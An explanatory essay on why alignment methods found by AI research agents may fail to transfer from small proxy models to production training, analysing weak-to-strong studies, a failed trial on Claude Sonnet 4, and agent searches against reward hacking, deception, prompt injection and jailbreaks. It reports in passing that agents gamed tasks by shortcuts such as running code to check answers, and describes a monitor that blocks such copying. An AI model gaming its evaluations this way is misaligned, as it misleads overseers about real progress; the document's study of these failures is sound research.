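# Why results from automated alignment research may fail to transfer to production training

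## What is automated alignment research, and what would it mean for a result to transfer?

Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI agents carry out with little human direction. Alignment research is the search for ways to make an AI model behave as its developers and users intend, for example by telling the truth under pressure or refusing to help with a crime. An agent that does this work, called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), devises a training method, writes the code, trains a small model with it, checks the score and tries again. After a few days it may have a method that scores very well. The result transfers if the same method also improves the large model that a developer is about to release.

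AI already does a good deal of the research at the companies that face this question. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026, up from 1% in March. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out went to safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher.

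The longer-term plan depends even more on transfer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a programme in which each generation of agents does the alignment research for the next, more capable generation. Nearly every useful finding would then have to work on a model other than the one it came from.

### What alignment research tries to change

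A model can be very capable and still misbehave in ways researchers can name and count. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents working on ten of these failures. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. Deception, as the paper uses the term, is stating under pressure something the model knows to be false. Susceptibility to prompt injection means following instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or document. Reward hacking is exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. The other six are compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation and concealing uncertainty.

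An alignment method is meant to make such behaviour rarer while keeping the model useful for ordinary tasks. A model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of college-level knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

### The stages of production training

Production training is the full process a developer uses to train a model it will release. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, explains that this process runs in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the model's saved state) that the previous stage produced.

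Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection, and acquires most of its abilities this way. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Its developers then trained it on about 100 billion more tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, a step called mid-training.

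In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a much smaller set of example inputs with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer can then train a separate reward model to predict those choices and optimise the main model against it, or train the main model directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons are used because it is hard to write down a single correct response that would teach politeness or harmlessness.

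In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, in which case this stage overlaps with preference training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

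These stages affect one another's results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced one open model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the preference stage, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Developers also go through the stages repeatedly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. An alignment method is usually one proposed addition to this process, such as a dataset, a different training objective or a way of correcting labels.

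### The agent's loop

The AARs in Chen and colleagues' study were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, working in teams of five on the same failure. Before the search began, four other agents surveyed the literature. Each AAR read the survey and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods. It then wrote up its favourite as a short paper, before it had any results. A monitoring model read the code and blocked the method if it copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data. The AAR trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the score and code went to a shared forum, where the other agents could build on them. The AAR then opened a fresh session with a file of notes on its past attempts and repeated the process. The search ran for up to 48 hours. This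 kind of search, which tries many changes in turn and builds on those that raise the score, is called hill-climbing.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an earlier system with fewer rules. It ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with no prescribed workflow, because a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents perform worse in development runs. But it did give each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because without one the agents converged on a few similar ideas.

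Such a search needs fast, cheap experiments because most ideas fail. For each failure that Chen and colleagues studied, the best method was one of roughly 150 that the evaluator scored. Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, so each scored method took at most about an hour and a half on average. If every trial had lasted a week, the same five agents would have needed thirty weeks. Wen and colleagues chose a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion partly because each training run then took under two hours. Their search used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Even when Chen and colleagues let an agent work on an early checkpoint of a frontier model, they allowed it only to create training data, to keep each attempt cheap and fast.

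The agent also needs a number, since no person stands by to judge each result. Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for human beings, and the strong student for a future AI that is cleverer than its supervisors. Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a method closes:

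PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (fully supervised score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the fully supervised model 80% and the student 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Chen and colleagues measured headroom closed, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closes. For example, a model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half its headroom. They measured this on three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean. The mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

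Few alignment problems have a score this convenient. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work by Wen and colleagues, acknowledges that the team picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that alignment is full of fuzzy tasks because it can't be tested directly. Nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how well the results predict what a powerful model would do in that situation.

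### Proxy task and target setting

The proxy task is the small, scored problem, inexpensive to run, on which the agent searches for a method. The target setting is the model, data and training pipeline in which the method is meant to work. When the target is a frontier model in its developer's pipeline, the proxy task and the target setting differ in almost every respect.

| | Proxy task | Production training |
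|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 to 7 billion parameters for Chen and colleagues; 4 billion for the student of Wen and colleagues | 375 billion parameters for the flagship of *K2-Horizon* |
| Data | One narrow dataset, or examples that the agent assembles | Trillions of tokens of text, then demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks |
| Baseline | The untrained model, or a weak teacher | The developer's existing training recipe |
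| Length of training | From 30 minutes to two hours | Several stages in sequence, the first of them very long |
| Number of goals | One, sometimes with a check on general ability | Science, code, helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more, all in one model |
| Cost of a trial | A short run on a small model, with an automatic score | Time on production infrastructure, and slow tests for failures that appear only over days of work |

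The difference in baselines is probably the easiest of these to overlook. On the proxy task, the baseline is a model that has had no training against the failure in question, while in production it is a recipe that may already include a good deal of alignment training. A method could work as intended and still add nothing in production, because the developer had already fixed the problem another way.

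The goals can also conflict. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another, which an agent working on a single failure has no reason to notice. Wen and colleagues add requirements that no benchmark score covers, such as using hardware efficiently and fitting a company's existing infrastructure.

### Transfer as a comparison of two gains

A method transfers when its benefit on the proxy task also appears in the target setting. To check this one needs four measurements, with and without the method in each place:

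gain on the proxy task = score with the method − score of the baseline, both on the proxy task

gain in the target setting = score with the method − score of the baseline, both in the target setting

A good final score in production proves nothing by itself, since the model might have done just as well without the method.

Suppose a method raises a small model's honesty score from 60 to 80, and a production model trained in the usual way scores 70. If adding the method raises the production model's score to about 90, the gain holds. If the score rises only to 76, the gain has shrunk from 20 points to six. If the score is 70.4, the gain has vanished, provided that the noise floor (the size of difference that chance alone would often produce) is around a point. If the score falls to 66, the effect has reversed, and the developer would have done better without the method.

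A test has to be precise to distinguish a gain that disappeared from one that only shrank. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. The method may have had no effect, or a small one that a larger test would have detected.

Whether a gain transfers can also depend on how it is measured. Raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 adds 20 points and closes half the headroom. A production model that already scores 85 would close half of its own headroom by reaching 92.5, but it would gain only 7.5 points. Neither measure is wrong, but anyone who claims that a method transferred should say which they used.

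Transfer in this sense is about the setting, so a method can transfer even when the measure used to evaluate it is poor. If an honesty benchmark mostly rewards cautious phrasing, a method that teaches cautious phrasing may transfer fully to a frontier model without making it any more honest.

### Replication and generalisation

Replication means running the same experiment again in the same setting. Chen and colleagues did this for the methods that human researchers had proposed as a comparison, training the same model three times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run). These repeats help show whether a score was luck, but not how a method would perform on another model.

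A trained model generalises if it behaves well on inputs unlike those it learned from. Wen and colleagues trained their student on two collections of chat preferences and also tested it on two others. Chen and colleagues evaluated their trained models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI tests another in simulated conversations and a judge model scores the behaviour. Both are tests of generalisation because they give new inputs to a model that has already been trained. Testing whether a method transfers requires applying it afresh in another setting and comparing the result with that setting's own baseline.

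Researchers use these words loosely. Chen and colleagues write that their methods "replicate on a much larger model", which is a modest test of transfer. Social scientists use more careful terms and would call this a question of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for other subjects, treatments, outcomes and contexts.

The distinction matters because a method can pass the easier tests and fail the one a developer cares about. A small model might become more honest every time someone reruns the training, and stay honest on questions it wasn't trained on, while the same recipe does nothing for a frontier model. In one intermediate test, Wen and colleagues took two methods that their agents had found on chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. They used the same pair of models and adjusted the training settings, but left the methods unchanged. A failure in this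 kind of test is fairly easy to trace, because the data changes and most other things stay fixed. A failure in production is harder to trace, because the model, data, baseline and training pipeline all change at once.

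## What happened when an agent-found method was tried on a production model?

When Wen and colleagues tried an agent-found method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it made no detectable difference. The method came from a search in which nine agents had beaten two human researchers by a wide margin at training a small model. The agents' best method from that search had worked almost as well on mathematics as on the chat data where they found it. The failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is useful to study because Wen and colleagues published the method, its score on the proxy task and their own guess at what went wrong.

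### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem that the agents worked on, which is how people can train a model whose work they cannot reliably check. For example, if an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer can say with confidence whether the code is safe to run. No such assistant existed in 2023, so the OpenAI team had a small model supervise a large one instead.

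The researchers first train the small model on correct answers. This weak teacher then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong, and the large model trains on those labels. Finally, the researchers train a fresh copy of the large model on the correct answers to measure how well it could have done. Later studies, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), have kept the same steps.

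The student can outperform its teacher if earlier training gave it knowledge that the labels lack. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can often recognise a wrong solution, and mostly correct labels may be enough to train it to judge solutions by their correctness. But the student may instead learn to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. If it imitated the teacher perfectly, it would get the same score as the teacher, and the PGR would be zero.

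The accuracy gain that a given PGR represents depends on the gap between the teacher and the fully supervised model. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the fully supervised model gets 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4%. If full supervision had reached only 62%, a PGR of 0.97 would mean a gain of less than two points. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

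Human researchers had trouble making weak-to-strong methods transfer long before agents took up the problem. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting, and they had the most difficulty with data from a real product. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap with no special method, but on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered about a tenth. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, adding a training term that rewarded the student for trusting its own predictions raised the typical share of the gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess puzzles, made little difference on language tasks and did not improve the reward model.

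### The search on chat preferences

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a similar task, in which a model is given a user's request and two responses and has to pick the better one. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, meaning it had only been through pretraining. Both are open models.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four known approaches. The first trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and the second only on those the teacher was confident about. The third used the student's own untrained judgments instead of the teacher's labels. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher decide. Their best PGR was 0.23.

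The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Some of that score depended on their different starting directions. Anthropic reports that without different starting directions, the agents reached almost three times the human score, which is perhaps two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. The comparison with the humans also slightly favors the agents, who could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep the best result.

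Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. Each depends on the models or the data meeting some condition, and the last column of the table lists the condition implied by the method's design.

| Method | PGR on chat preferences | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Finds a direction in the strong model's internal activity that seems to separate true from false, then makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that make its answers confident and consistent | The strong model represents the right answer internally in a form that a simple probe can find |
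| EM posterior labelling | 0.78 | Weighs each of the teacher's labels against the strong model's own opinion | The strong model has a definite and mostly correct opinion when asked directly |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal map of the data | Examples with the same answer lie near each other on that map |
| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the labels that the teacher is sure of, then on all of them | The teacher is right more often when it is confident |
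| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trusts labels that the student learns from easily and softens the others | Correct labels are easier to learn than wrong ones |

### Mathematics and code

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new subjects, where the model had to judge whether a mathematical solution or a piece of code was correct. They had not let the agents search for methods on these subjects because the agents kept finding ways around the problem, such as running the code to see if it worked.

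According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. It therefore kept nearly all of its benefit on mathematics and about half on code, where its PGR was still double that of the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

Wen and colleagues traced the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions (the answers a model gives with no training or examples for the task), which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The student and teacher models stayed the same throughout, so the change of subject alone weakened the predictions the method relied on.

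### How EM posterior labelling works

The method that the team tried on Claude Sonnet 4 treats both the teacher's label and the strong model's own prediction as evidence about the right answer. If it can estimate how reliable the teacher is on each example, it can combine the two and correct some wrong labels before training. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden (here, the right answers) and refitting the model that produced the estimate. The posterior is the probability of an answer given all the evidence.

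1. The method asks the untrained strong model for its opinion. The model sees both responses and a prompt that calls for "A" or "B", and the method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. The difference between their logarithms is the preference margin. With three wordings of the prompt, and the responses in both orders, each example yields six margins. Their average gives the model's prior, meaning its probability for A before the teacher's label comes in, and their spread indicates how stable that opinion is.
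2. It estimates two error rates for the teacher on each example. The true-positive rate is how often the teacher answers A when A is right, and the false-positive rate is how often it answers A when B is right. Both depend on features of the example, such as how confident the teacher is and whether the strong model agrees. The method has no correct answers to check against, so it picks the rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
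3. It combines the prior and the teacher's label by Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each answer.
4. It adjusts these probabilities, keeping them sharp where the evidence is clear and softening them where it is not.
5. It trains the student on the results, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and recomputes the labels. It does this twice. Afterwards the student answers alone, and the rest of the machinery is no longer needed.

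The third step does the correcting. When the teacher answers A, Bayes' rule gives

probability of A = (TPR × prior) / (TPR × prior + FPR × (1 − prior))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take a teacher with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3. If the strong model thinks A very unlikely and its prior is 0.1, the probability of A is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. B is now the likelier answer, and the label flips. If the strong model has no opinion and its prior is 0.5, the probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), which is 0.7. That is just the teacher's own reliability, and the method has corrected nothing.

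With this teacher, a label of A flips only if the prior is below 0.3. A prior of 0.45 lowers the probability from 0.7 to about 0.66, so the label stays A. The method can therefore help a lot when the strong model's priors are confident and mostly correct, but it can barely help when they are close to 0.5.

Confident errors by the strong model are more dangerous. If the teacher correctly answers A and the strong model is confident in B, the same arithmetic turns a correct label into a wrong one. This would be enough to make the student worse than training on the teacher's labels alone would.

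### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied EM posterior labelling to a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat responses, using Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Their best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points. They report that the model's preference margins on the production comparisons were too weak for meaningful label correction.

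The worked example shows why that would remove the benefit. If most priors lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a teacher like the one above keeps nearly all its labels, including the wrong ones. The student then trains on roughly the same data as it would have without the method, so the expected gain is close to zero.

Weak margins would also spoil the second step, the estimate of the teacher's reliability. The chance that the teacher answers A is TPR × prior + FPR × (1 − prior), which is the average of the two rates when the prior is 0.5. A teacher with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would then answer A half the time, but so would one with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, or one that answers at random. The method has no correct answers to compare against, so without help from the strong model it can't distinguish a good teacher from a useless one. This problem follows from the equations, but Wen and colleagues mention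 only the lack of label correction.

The quality of the production labels may have mattered as well. A better teacher makes fewer errors to correct, and its labels are harder to overturn. If the teacher chooses A 90% of the time when A is right and 10% of the time when A is wrong, the prior for A has to fall below 0.1 before a label of A flips. Production preference labels are probably a good deal better than those of a model with half a billion parameters. If so, even a strong model with confident predictions would have improved the labels less than it did on the proxy task. Wen and colleagues don't say how accurate the production labels were, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall this explains.

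### Was it the best method?

Anthropic's two accounts of the study differ on which method the team tried on the production model. The news post calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. In the technical report, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as EM posterior labelling, which had a PGR of 0.78. The consistency search scored higher, at 0.93, as did the method that reached 0.97, which they do not name.

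The technical report is more specific and was written by the people who ran the trial, so its account is probably the correct one. If so, the method that failed on Sonnet 4 was not the highest-scoring one, and the method that did best on mathematics and code may never have been tried in production.

EM posterior labelling may be the second method from the mathematics and code tests, though the published accounts don't make this clear. Both rely heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions. If they are the same method, the code test had already revealed the weakness that later appeared in production. But Anthropic describes the two methods in those tests as the agents' highest-performing, and EM posterior labelling's PGR of 0.78 doesn't fit that description, since another method scored 0.93.

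### Did the researchers ask the model the wrong way?

Wen and colleagues suspect that the failure was due to poor elicitation, meaning that they did not get the model to use or reveal knowledge it already had. They had asked Sonnet 4 to choose between A and B in a single token. They did not try letting it reason first, or scoring each response by the probability the model assigned to its text. On this view, Sonnet 4 could have judged the production data usefully, but the single-token format did not bring this out. Anthropic adds that the team evaluated only one idea.

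There is fairly good evidence that such a question can miss much of a model's knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested pretrained Llama 3 models on truthfulness, mathematics and the helpfulness of responses. (Jiaxin Wen is the first author of both studies.) Even with a carefully optimised prompt, the models' zero-shot answers were often no better than guessing. The researchers then had the models label the same kinds of data using a procedure that starts from a few random labels and adds or revises others one at a time. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from the rest and no labels contradict each other. Models trained on these labels scored 90.9% on the truthfulness test, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct answers.

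The same study included a production-scale experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the model in the failed trial. The pretrained version labelled 5,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, with no human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus then graded this assistant against one trained with production-grade human labels. The two were level on average, but the assistant trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

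The pretrained model could therefore judge chat responses well enough for its judgments to be used in training, at least when the researchers asked in the right way. This makes the elicitation explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since the two experiments used different data and Wen, Ankner and colleagues do not report the model's forced-choice margins. Their procedure also failed on a preference they invented for poems that mention the sun. The model's labels were no better than chance, because the preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. Some of what a company wants from its assistant may be similarly particular. If the production comparisons reflected such preferences, more careful questioning would not have helped much.

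Better elicitation could also make the agents' method unnecessary. Suppose the strong model's prior for A is 0.95 and the teacher, with the same rates as before, answers B. The probability of A is still about 0.89. When the strong model's priors are this firm, the final labels mostly follow them, so researchers could train on the strong model's own labels instead. A fair retrial would need to include that simpler option as a baseline. Otherwise, researchers could attribute a gain to EM posterior labelling when it came from asking the strong model a better question.

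### Or do agents fit their methods to the proxy task?

Wen and colleagues also offer a broader explanation. They write that the agents' ideas "tend to exploit structures specific to the dataset and models" on which the agents found them, and that a method will transfer only if the new setting has the same structure. Philosophers of science would call such a structure a support factor.

The two explanations are compatible. EM posterior labelling relied on a strong model with informative margins, and it lacked that on the production data when the researchers asked for a single letter. Better elicitation might bring it back. But the explanations predict different results in the next trial. If the elicitation was at fault, a better scoring procedure should restore most of the gain. If agents generally fit their methods to the proxy task, fixing this condition may only reveal another that fails,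 and other methods from the same search should also have problems in production.

Other results in the study partly support the broader explanation. The second method also collapsed on code, even though the researchers kept the same two models. The shortcuts that agents found on mathematics and code are further evidence, since they worked only because of how the researchers had built those datasets. But the best method improved results on both new subjects without any change to its design. An agent that had only learned the quirks of one chat dataset would probably not have produced such a method.

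The two techniques that Burns and colleagues devised by hand also worked on some tasks and not on others, so this problem isn't unique to methods found by agents. But the agents tried far more ideas than two people could in a week and kept those with the highest score, which gave them many more chances to find something that suits one pair of models and one dataset.

Wen and colleagues recommend that agents search on several datasets at once, which should make it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting any one of them. Agents can also search directly on the target model, as Chen and colleagues later had them do with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Those agents closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model closed 72%.

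### How much can one failed trial show?

The trial shows that a high PGR on a small model is not enough to justify adopting an agent-found method in production. The method recovered more than three-quarters of the gap on the proxy task but made no detectable difference in the production configuration that the researchers tried.

A single trial is very weak evidence of how often such methods fail. Even if nine out of ten agent-found methods transferred to production, a single trial would still fail one time in ten. The team also chose the method for its own reasons, not at random, and the choice may have been unlucky because this method relies heavily on the strong model's direct opinions.

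The result also doesn't show that the effect was exactly zero, although The Decoder reported in its headline that the results vanished in production. The half point came from the best of several configurations, so it is more likely to overstate the benefit than understate it. Wen and colleagues don't give the size of the noise floor, but detecting a difference this small takes many test questions. If two models each answer about 70% of questions correctly on separate tests, researchers need roughly 67,000 questions per model before a half-point difference is twice its standard error. They need fewer if both models answer the same questions, though random variation between training runs increases the number.

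The half-point difference is also hard to compare with the results on the small model, because nobody has published a PGR for Sonnet 4. Calculating one would require the scores of a teacher and a fully supervised model on the production data. The method recovered 2.5% of the gap if those scores were 20 points apart, but half of it if they were one point apart. A wide gap seems more likely to me, but the published figures are consistent with either.

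The most useful missing comparison is with the human-tuned methods, which Wen and colleagues do not report trying on Sonnet 4. If one of those methods had gained five points on the same data, the problem would be the agents' method. If they had all gained half a point as well, the more likely cause would be the production data or the way the researchers questioned the model.

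## Which agent-found methods have carried over, and to what?

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study had a much better outcome than the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. For each of ten alignment failures, their agents found a method that worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and again on a larger model. But the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers did not add any of the methods to a developer's full production training.

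For each failure, the researchers considered only small open models that scored below 0.9 out of 1 on every safety benchmark for that failure, and picked the one with the most room to improve. They also required scores above 0.05, because a model that scores near zero may lack an ability that no alignment method can supply.

All five models in the study had already been instruction-tuned by their developers. The "untrained" baseline is therefore an instruction-tuned model that the agents have not yet modified, which is a little more realistic than the raw base model in the weak-to-strong study.

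### How the score discourages narrow wins

For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of headroom that a method closes:

closed(b) = (score on b − baseline on b) / (1 − baseline on b)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that gets worse has closed a negative share. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean that the agents tried to raise is

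overall score = (closed(1) × closed(2) × closed(3))^(1/3)

Suppose one method closes 90% of the headroom on one benchmark and 10% on each of the other two, while another closes 35% on all three. The ordinary average is slightly higher for the first method, at 36.7% against 35%, but its geometric mean is only 20.8%, while the second method's is still 35%. Scoring by geometric mean also gives an agent using the first method a good reason to work on the two weak benchmarks. Raising one of the 10% results to 20% would multiply the overall score by 1.26, while raising the 90% result to 100% would multiply it by less than 1.04.

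The drawback is that a poor result on one benchmark can pull down the whole score. On sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies that it closed less than a tenth on the third. A low overall score may therefore mean that a method is weak everywhere, or that it works well on most benchmarks and barely at all on one.

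### New benchmarks, larger models and simulated conversations

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. The table also lists the held-out benchmark for each failure (a test the agents neither saw nor received scores from) and the larger model on which the researchers tried the method.

| Alignment failure | Model in the search | Headroom closed | Held-out benchmark | Larger model |
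|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | New scenarios that give the model a reason to deceive | Gemma-2-9B |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | Olmo-3-7B |
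| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 57% | Cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark in the search | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checks of whether summaries match their sources | Llama-3.1-8B |
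| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions | Phi-4 14B |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Conversations in which the user presses a false premise | Qwen3.5-4B |

For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect outside the benchmarks used in the search, and each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would win about once in a thousand times.

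Some of the held-out benchmarks are more demanding than others. The researchers required each one to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search, reasoning that lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, may need separate fixes. The held-out prompt-injection test used a new format, in which the model acts as an agent with tools. The power-seeking test only used different games from the same collection, and the privacy test a different regulation from the same benchmark. Success on those two is weaker evidence that a method would work on anything a user might type than success on the prompt-injection test.

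To test larger models, the researchers took the leading methods for each failure and chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. They then used that method to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size and compared the result with the larger model's own baseline. They report that the gain held in all ten cases. In four of them, the larger model also came from a different developer's family, such as the move from Llama to Phi for power seeking, so those methods did not depend on features specific to one family. However, the researchers measured the gain on the same held-out benchmark they had used to choose the method, which slightly favors that method.

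The Petri audits don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't use them to choose anything. In each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a new scenario meant to provoke the failure and talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A second instance of Sonnet 4.6 rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The agents' methods beat the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length. On the larger models they scored "at or below the baseline", which may include ties.

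The search seems fairly repeatable, at least for deception. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the gap in the published run and 85% on average across several runs.

Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on the search benchmarks for all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not revise it after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They report tests on larger models only for the agents' methods, so, as with the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, we can't tell whether agents' methods carry over better or worse than people's.

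### Why the deception method may have carried over

Gemma-2-2B can say that the capital of Australia is Canberra when someone asks it plainly. It may answer differently if the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing answer, or if it has to continue a passage that already names Sydney. The agents' best method for deception trains the model to stick to its plain answer:

1. It asks the model a few hundred ordinary questions and records the answers.
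2. It adds pressure to the same questions and trains the model to give its original answers anyway.
3. It plants a false statement in a passage and trains the model to correct it before continuing. A matching example has a true statement in the same wording, which the model should accept. The two examples differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model cannot succeed by contradicting everything.
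4. It mixes in harmless extra instructions, such as a request for a particular format, and trains the model to follow them. Without these, the model might learn to ignore any text that comes with a question.

The dataset has between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. The text the model learns to produce comes from its own answers, apart from some short fixed phrases and simple reformatting.

This method needs a model that answers correctly when it is not under pressure, and larger models usually meet that condition more easily. EM posterior labelling needed the strong model to have clear preferences, which Claude Sonnet 4 did not show in the production trial. This difference suggests that a rough way to predict whether a method will work on a new model is to ask whether the condition it depends on becomes easier or harder to meet.

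Recipes like this one also rebuild their data from each model they are used to train. About 74% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed used the target model's own outputs. That probably helped them carry over, since the examples match each new model's knowledge and style, but Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. A larger model might also give in to pressure less often before training, so the method could work as intended and still produce a smaller gain.

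### What happened when agents saw only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues suspected that the methods generalised because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. To check, they gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and tested the winning method on three others, with mixed results.

| Benchmark | Did the agents receive scores from it? | Headroom closed |
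|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The method worked almost as well on InjecAgent, a benchmark it was not developed on, as on the one the agents had used to develop it. This fourth result appears only in the chart. It doesn't fit the written account, which covers the first three results and concludes that the method was specific to one benchmark's surface features.

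InjecAgent was also the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. A method from this much narrower search would have passed that test easily, while making the model worse on one of the Tensor Trust benchmarks and barely better on the other. One possible reason is that Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material the model is processing, while the Tensor Trust attacks come from an online game in which players try to break one another's prompts. A single held-out benchmark is a fairly weak safeguard, because a method can pass when that benchmark happens to resemble the one used in the search.

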